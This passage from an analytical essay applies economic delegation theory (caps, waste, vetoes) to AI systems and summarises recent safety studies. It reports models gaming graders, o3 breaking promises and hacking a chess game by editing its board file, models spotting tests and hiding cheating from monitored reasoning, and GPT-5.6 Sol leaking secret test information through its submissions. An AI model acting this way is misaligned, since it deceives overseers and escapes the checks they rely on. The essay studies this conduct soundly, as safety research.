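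An earlier note, Ambrus and Egorov (2013), *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, corrected the 2006 paper by Amador, Werning and Angeletos on commitments to save. The original had ruled out waste in the best plan when there are only two states, but the note showed that the best plan can include it. Attaching a cost to high spending can separate a person who urgently needs the money from one who is merely tempted, since the first is more willing to bear the cost.

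*Money burning in the theory of delegation* (Amador and Bagwell, 2020) gives sufficient conditions for the best contract to include waste, and simple conditions for a plain cap to be best when waste is impossible. Amador and Bagwell's earlier paper on tariff caps identified when an interval remains best even though waste is available. Amador and colleagues have since extended their test for menus with gaps to cases where waste is available.

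With squared losses, a cost that the principal bears in full affects both parties in the same way as added variance in the action, as McGovern and colleagues also point out. Lotteries could not improve on the best menu for the underreacting agent, so waste cannot either if the principal bears its full cost. Waste helps her only if she bears a share ρ < 1 of its cost. For example, an employer bears part of the cost of paperwork if it has to pay more to keep the staff who do it.

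To make the underreacting agent take 2.975 in the rare states, the principal has to make its ordinary choices unattractive. An agent in state 0.95 gives up 2.025² ≈ 4.1 by taking 2.975, so every action up to 0.95 must carry a cost of at least that much. The agent pays it in 95% of cases. A principal who bears some of it should settle for a smaller jump, to an action of 0.95 + v, where

v = 0.10125/(0.95ρ + 0.05).

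If she bears 1% of the cost, the rare action is 2.65 and her total loss is 0.033. If she bears 10%, the rare action falls to 1.65 and her loss rises to 0.134. Above about 16%, the best menu gives her a lower loss than this use of waste.

For an overreacting agent, a very high cost on every action above 0.975 works just like a cap, and the agent never incurs it. A cost that rose by 4 for each unit above 0.95 would make the agent take exactly θ in the rare states, but the agent would bear an average cost of 0.005, while the principal's loss would fall by only 0.00001 compared with the cap. In the indistinguishable version, an action costs the same whether or not the rare event has occurred, so the irreducible loss remains.

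### A right of veto

A principal can let the agent propose an action and keep the right to reject it, without checking the situation or imposing a penalty. If she rejects the proposal, a default action takes effect. Dessein finds that this veto usually leaves her worse off than full delegation, even though she uses it only when she prefers the default, because the agent changes his proposals to avoid rejection.

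In the uniform benchmark with a bias of 0.1, the principal's default is 0.5, the action she would take without advice. An agent in state 0.55 would like 0.65. If it proposed that and she inferred the state, she would reject the proposal, because 0.5 is closer to 0.55. An agent in a slightly higher state is tempted to exaggerate so that she accepts, so she has to distrust proposals somewhat above 0.5. In equilibrium, the agent gets 0.5 in all states from 0.4 to 0.6 and proposes 0.9 in all states from 0.6 to 0.8. In the remaining states it proposes its own ideal action and she accepts. Her loss is 0.0153, compared with 0.0100 if she had given up the veto. When the conflict is extreme, the veto is worth these distortions because an unrestricted agent does so much harm.

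In 2008 Tymofiy Mylovanov studied a principal who can also choose the default in advance. He found that a veto with a well-chosen default can do as well as the best menu, so the principal does not have to commit to the whole menu. In the benchmark, the right default is the best cap, 0.9. When the state is below 0.8, the agent proposes its ideal action, which the principal prefers to 0.9. When the state is higher, she prefers 0.9 to the agent's ideal, so she rejects anything above it. Her loss is 0.0087, the same as with the cap.

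The default matters just as much in the running example. With an overreacting agent and a default of 0.975, the principal rejects every enormous proposal and loses 0.00001. If the default is instead action 0 (doing nothing), the agent can propose 1.95 in the rare states. The principal will accept because 0 is just as far from the action she wants, and her loss rises to 0.048.

With an underreacting agent, a default of 0 makes the veto useless. When the agent proposes 0.97 in a rare state, the principal would prefer 2.97, but she accepts because rejecting would move the action even further away. A default of 1.353, the best menu's single high action, reproduces that menu and its loss of 0.153. The principal accepts proposals up to 0.547 and rejects anything between 0.547 and 1.353, which she takes as a sign of a rare state. The veto then works only because the default is higher than any action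 the agent would choose for itself.

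## Do AI systems disagree with people only in rare situations?

The agent in the running example gives the principal exactly what she wants in 95% of cases. Whether an AI system does something similar depends on how often it wants something different from what its users or developers want, and on what it does in those situations. Studies of ordinary use measure the combined effect of these two factors, while studies of staged conflicts measure only the second.

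### Ordinary use

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) reports that Google's model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests that tempted it to, but that in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. This finding alone does not show which version of the running example applies. A model that reads the answers from a hidden file takes an extra action, which the developer could block, as with the overreacting agent. But if a model writes code that passes the tests without working properly, the grader cannot distinguish that code from good code.

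OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used automated graders to check the last reply in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. GPT-5.4 broke the rules on harassment in about 63 of every 100,000 replies, on extremism in 5 and on self-harm in 4. The earlier GPT-5.2 made up facts in about 268 of every 100,000.

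All of these rates are far below 5%. When a model writes forbidden content on request, it is usually answering as it does in every other conversation, while OpenAI wants a refusal. The principal's ideal action shifts while the agent's stays the same, as in the underreaction and indistinguishable versions. But OpenAI can read the request as well as the reply, so it does not have to infer the situation from the model's choice.

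Another misbehaviour, calculator hacking, shows that the classification can depend on who the principal is. The model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. A developer who reads the browser log can tell this from a real search, but a user who sees only the answer cannot.

### A disagreement that depends on the user

Counts like these miss disagreements that appear only when conversations are compared. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) found one by comparing users. They gave 13 models access to a user's profile or inbox and asked them to recommend flights, health insurance or doctoral programmes from fixed lists of 200 options. The 32 invented users made identical requests but differed in five respects, including whether they were wealthy or in financial trouble.

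Across 325,000 experiments, eight of the 13 models systematically recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. Claude Opus 4.8, made by Anthropic, had the largest gap, at $198 for a flight and $284 a month for insurance. A wealthy traveller who says nothing about price may well prefer the better seat, so these gaps do not prove disagreement. But when users made their ideal action clear by asking for the cheapest flight, some models still recommended more expensive flights to the wealthy ones.

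| Model | Gap in recommended flight price between wealthy and poor users, all requests | Gap when the user asks for the cheapest flight |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $208 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $20 |

When users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor users. The cheapest available flight cost $91, but each answer contained five flights, so the average had to be somewhat higher than that.

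A user's wealth doesn't matter when she wants the cheapest flight, but the model picks more expensive flights for wealthier users. This overreaction is not rare, since half the invented users were wealthy. A cap works here, as the theory predicts. When users stated a price limit, set at the 25th percentile of the list, the price gap fell close to zero for most of the capable models, although not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The limit was part of the request, so a model could still ignore it. Software that refused to book anything above the limit would enforce a true menu.

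Unlike the principal in the running example, this user can decide whether she needs a cap without any information from the agent, because the disagreement depends on her own wealth, which she knows.

### Staged conflicts

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model does what its developer wants or what it thinks will earn a high score. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one training run, before any safety training, and trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the automated grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other's, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished.

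Each copy then got a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and breaking the promise was the way to complete the task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

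The late version mostly followed the grader, so it disagrees with the developer only where the grader rewards something other than what the developer wants. In all other situations, a model that cares only about its score behaves exactly like one that cares about the developer's intentions. The developer therefore cannot tell from ordinary behaviour which of the two she has.

The promise task is a case of overreaction, because the developer could remove the file-editing tool. In a second task, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified figures in a regulatory report. Again, the two copies differed little early in training and a lot later. Here the developer cannot remove the harmful action, because the model has to be able to write reports. Someone who reads only the report cannot tell a false figure from a true one, so this task fits the indistinguishable version.

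These numbers describe unfinished models with implanted beliefs. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more salient, since the early version broke its promise less often after reading either kind than before. But the effect also appeared in models that other researchers had trained to exploit their graders. In one, based on the open model gpt-oss-120b, changing what the model believed the grader liked shifted its coding style by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. In another, based on Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

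Models also depart sharply from what people want when a task is impossible. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win a chess game against a program they could not beat. o3 hacked the game in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board. The older o1-preview tried to hack it in 36% of 123 runs. This is overreaction too, and a developer could prevent it by making the file read-only.

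A model that cheats 88% of the time in a staged conflict could still cheat very rarely in ordinary use. If one task in 10,000 were impossible to do honestly and a model cheated on 88% of those, it would cheat on about nine in every 100,000 tasks. Newer models may also behave better. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) covers a report that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

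The headline of that article implies that cheating when little is at stake is a sign of what a model will do when the stakes are higher. If this is right, frequent small disagreements are a sign that rare large ones may follow. The running example has no such warning sign, because the agent behaves perfectly in ordinary states. Neither the chess experiment nor the promise task can show which case is closer to the truth, since neither compares the same model's behaviour at low and high stakes.

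### Behaviour too rare to observe

Checking a sample of conversations can rule out only fairly common failures. OpenAI checked about 700,000 GPT-5.4 replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and assumed it would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times. A failure that occurs once in 35,000 replies would appear about 20 times in that sample, so OpenAI would almost certainly find it. A failure that occurs once in 10 million replies has only a 7% chance of appearing at all.

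With squared loss, a failure below the detectable rate can still matter a great deal if the disagreement is large. A failure that occurred once in 35,000 cases, with a disagreement of 84, would add as much to the principal's expected loss as the rare states in the running example, where the disagreement is 2. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that people use these models so much that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent after release.

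Researchers have several ways to estimate such rates without waiting for the events. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) summarizes a forecasting method that Jones and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. The method estimates how likely each query in a small test set is to produce the behaviour if the model answers it many times. It then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to predict how the risk grows as the number of queries becomes much larger.

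*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) estimates the probability of a rare event for one fixed input. It trains a copy of the model to make the event more likely, without needing an example of the event, then weights the copy's outputs in proportion to how likely the original model was to produce them. This can give a probability for an event that the original model has never shown. But a principal deciding whether to delegate needs the probability across all the situations the agent will meet.

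The most useful quantity for the theory would combine frequency and size. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates the probability that a response exceeds a given level of severity, for prompts drawn from a stated distribution. It tests the method on 12 models, with excessive use of computing resources as the severe behaviour. If P(x) is the probability that the disagreement is larger than x, the principal's expected loss from free choice is the integral of

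2x P(x)

over all x above 0. Suppose P(x) falls by a constant factor each time x doubles. The integral is finite only if that factor is more than four. Otherwise the size of the worst possible failure determines the loss, and more data on moderate failures cannot settle whether to delegate.

All these methods depend on the situations they sample. Williams and colleagues warn that a new model may get new tools, and that old conversations will not contain the situations in which it misuses them.

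### Stable preferences and recognizing the rare state

Delegation theory assumes that an agent ranks its options the same way whenever the state is the same. But the late version of o3 broke its promise in 87% of runs of one task, so its choices were partly random. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation, because the same model may reason about graders in coding tasks and follow simpler habits in conversation. In the flight experiment, the gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash was $175 when the model could open only two emails and $91 when it could read the whole inbox.

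On one reading, training makes the assumption of stable preferences more accurate. A preference for whatever the grader rewards is stable, as long as the state includes what the model believes about the grader. On this reading, o3 became more like an economic agent as training went on, because its choices depended more on one thing, what it believed the grader would reward.

The theory also assumes that the agent knows which state it is in. The flight experiment can distinguish a model that misses a fact from one that notices it but does not act on it. Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, looked up the user's finances in only 30% of trials and had almost no gap. GPT-5-nano found the information but made little use of it.

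Being tested is one state that models are very good at recognizing. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It correctly identified at least 98.9% of the test transcripts and mistook about 5% of real conversations for tests. In staged tests of honesty and rule-following, it reasoned about how people were overseeing it in 62% to 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% in real conversations.

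An AI system might instead agree with people only in rare situations. A developer who runs staged tests sees mainly situations that the model can recognize as tests, and these are a tiny share of the situations it will meet in use. Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that an agent that can distinguish safety training from ordinary task training can learn to respect safety rules only during safety training. Baum's argument is theoretical, but if it is right, an agent with a good test record could have a large bias elsewhere.

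### Knowing the bias and committing to a menu

Herrmann and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that the principal knows an AI system's bias. OpenAI's results show how far such bias can be measured. Before releasing a model, OpenAI has it rewrite the last reply in conversations with an earlier model, then counts the misbehaviour. For misbehaviours whose rate later changed by at least half, this method predicted the direction of change correctly 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, on the measure Williams and colleagues chose in advance, the forecasts were on average no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as under the previous model. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which was predicted to occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies but occurred in 35.2, mainly because the simulated conditions differed from the real ones.

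Even an accurate rate does not show how large the disagreement is. The developer could try to learn more from the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, which is a form of advice. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) includes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small training run that put pressure on this reasoning. Over the run, signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about cheating in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without that pressure, the mentions stayed roughly constant.

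The result is similar to the security example, where severity scores lose their meaning once the team acts on them. But here the model doesn't need to anticipate anything, because training rewards the runs in which it happens to reveal less.

Committing to a menu should be easier with software than with people. A company can withhold a tool or make a file read-only, and the limit holds whatever the agent prefers. It is harder to know which actions the menu contains. Højmark and colleagues describe a test by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had permission to submit intermediate versions of its work. The model hid code in these submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. Permission to submit work thus included an action that METR had not meant to allow.

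Penalties deter violations only while the chance of catching them is high enough. In Baum's model, an agent earns a reward for completing its mission and is penalized if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a rule. Further training can make the agent better at evading the monitor, so a penalty that was large enough at the start may become too small.

### Formal work on delegating to AI

Herrmann and colleagues propose judging an agent by its expected performance over the decisions likely to come up, which does not require its bias to be known or small. In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it and get nothing. She always opens it when she decides on her own. Bob knows one value that the box does not contain, but he values its contents at either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, with equal probability. Compared with always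 choosing correctly, Alice loses 1.67 on average if she decides and 1.75 if Bob does. His bias slightly outweighs his knowledge, so she should decide herself.

Access to better options can instead make delegation worthwhile. In another example, Alice and Bob think alike and want the same thing, but she can reach three boxes and he can reach five. Alice earns 0.67 on average and Bob earns 1.9, so she would gain from delegating even if he charged her 1.2 each time.

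Calculating averages of this kind requires a reliable estimate of how the agent behaves in the decisions that matter most. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a principal could learn by trial and error whether to delegate, but add that this works less well as the stakes rise. Trial and error also works badly for rare states. If the disagreement arises once in a thousand decisions, the principal will delegate about a thousand times on average before she first sees it.

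*Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) reverses the roles. An algorithm makes a public prediction, and the principal either acts on it or hands the decision to a person who has additional information. There are only two states and two actions, but each party's payoffs can depend on the state in almost any way. Each party then has a cutoff probability at which it switches actions, and the two disagree only when the probability lies between their cutoffs.

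Xu's example is an agency that screens reports of child maltreatment. Suppose the agency wants an investigation if the probability of maltreatment is above 0.3, while the social worker, who finds investigations burdensome, wants one only above 0.6. The algorithm puts the probability at 0.4. If the worker's knowledge will move it to 0.2 or 0.7, the agency should let the worker decide, because the two agree in both cases. If the worker's knowledge will instead move it to 0.35 or 0.7, the agency should order the investigation itself, because at 0.35 the worker would drop a case that the agency wants to pursue. Xu proves that delegation is strictly better only when the person's information puts the probability below both cutoffs or above both.

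A better-informed person can therefore be a worse delegate. Suppose the algorithm puts the probability at 0.65. A worker with no further information investigates, as the agency wants. A worker whose knowledge moves the probability to either 0.5 or 0.8 drops the cases at 0.5, even though the agency wants to investigate them. The same reasoning applies if an AI system is the informed party. Disagreement over a narrow range of beliefs is harmless if the system's information is good enough to move its beliefs outside that range.

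In Fudenberg and Liang's medical example, an aligned system becomes more useful and a misaligned one more harmful as the principal reveals more patient traits. They find that the principal should reveal traits that identify rare groups of patients with a high need for treatment and keep the remaining patients in one group.

Restricting models' access to information can narrow these gaps or widen them. In the flight experiment, blocking access to financial information cut the gaps from between $92 and $198 to at most $17. But blocking employment information raised GPT-5.5's insurance gap from $122 to $171 a month, because the model relied more on the financial information that remained.

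### The case for and against using delegation theory

The best argument for the theory is that it sorts failures by the remedy they need, and the experiments above support this where they test it. When asked for the cheapest flight, some models still steered wealthy users to expensive ones, but a numerical limit mostly stopped this. The theory requires only that an AI system choose consistently, not that it have intentions. The more a model's behavior depends on what it expects a grader to reward, the easier its choices are to predict.

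However, the theory treats the agent's preferences as fixed, while a developer can retrain the agent. Højmark and colleagues doubt that retraining always removes the problem, because it may teach a model only what the grader rewards in that setting. If so, retraining changes the model's beliefs about graders but not its preferences, which is closer to what the theory assumes.

The more serious objection is that language models mostly write text and code, which have no natural order, much like the choice between drafting a contract and asking a lawyer. The theory can't be used to decide where to set a limit for these tasks, and none of the studies measured the size of a disagreement on a scale that would let the principal calculate one.

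The evidence is also lopsided. Nearly all the staged conflicts involve an agent that does something extra, such as editing a file or breaking a promise, because such actions are easy to detect. It is harder to detect an agent that does slightly too little in a serious case, and none of these studies tests for that on a scale where the right response jumps. The low rates in ordinary use therefore provide the least evidence about the versions of the running example in which the principal's losses are hardest to reduce.
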